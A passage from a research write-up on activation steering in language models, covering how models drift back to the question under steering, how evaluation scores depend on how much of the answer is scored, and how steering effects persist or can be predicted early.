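Fine-tuning had a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of a model drifting off topic, admitting the mistake and then answering the question. They trained it only on the text from the admission onward, so that it wouldn't learn to drift, and recalibrated the steering strengths afterwards. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat, so it had learned to write corrections without getting better at correcting itself under steering. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training while the steering is active, which might work better.

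*Steering Awareness* (2025) reports a larger gap between detecting steering and resisting it. Models fine-tuned to report when they were being steered detected up to 95.5 percent of pushes toward new concepts, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. But on PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering affected these models 4 to 25 percentage points more than it had before the fine-tuning.

### The score depends on how much of the text is read

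Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a feature makes a model write about body positions. The steered model writes ten sentences. It discusses standing and sitting in the first two, admits a mistake in the third, and explains probability in the other seven. The experimenter counts steering as successful if more than half of the sentences are about body positions.

| Text scored | Sentences about body positions | Verdict |
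|---|---|---|
| First two sentences | 2 of 2 | Success |
| Whole answer | 2 of 10 | Failure |

The edit was the same at every token, and both verdicts are correct for the text they cover. Under other criteria, the recovery can make the steering look more successful, so the whole answer scores higher than the first two sentences. On AxBench, the first two sentences would get 0 for the instruction and therefore 0 overall, while the whole answer might get 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.2 overall.

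Even a small chance of returning to the question adds up over a long text. Suppose every answer begins off topic, and after each sentence there is a 5 percent chance that the model returns to the question for good. The share of answers still off topic at sentence $n$ is then $0.95^{\,n-1}$. This share is 100 percent at the first sentence, 63 percent at the tenth, and 80 percent on average over all ten. An experimenter could report any of these three numbers as the effect of the same edit.

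In the main experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, explicit recoveries are too rare to have an effect this large. If each one raised the score by 50 points, a 3.8 percent recovery rate would raise the average by only 1.9 points. With the added instruction, the same calculation gives 7.4 points. Silent recoveries would add an unknown amount to both figures.

The effect of steering doesn't always fade, however. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to reduce expressions of doubt. This removed at least 99 percent of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph. The difference may be because an answer without doubt still fits the question, whereas a text about body positions conflicts with the question.

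The text can also carry an effect forward after steering has stopped. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few. Across four models and five tasks, this often preserved much of the effect of steering throughout the answer. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Zhu and Zhu don't determine whether the effect travels through the generated words or through the edited activations, which the model can still use when generating later tokens. Giving the opening words to a fresh, unsteered model, as McKenzie and colleagues did with off-topic text, would separate the two. In Xie's results on maths problems, the opening word alone worked nearly as well as fading steering, which suggests that the words can sometimes produce most of the effect.

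Early measurements can still help predict the outcome of steering. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the first six generated tokens to predict whether the finished text would be steered too weakly, successfully or too strongly. On new concepts, its average F1 score across the three outcomes was around 0.7 out of a possible 1. It detected excessive steering well but misclassified 20 to 37 percent of successful texts as steered too weakly.

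Scores that involve no generated text need the same caution. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how far steering shifted a model's preference between two given answers. The shifts carried over well to new questions of the same kind, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but only unevenly to answers the model wrote freely.
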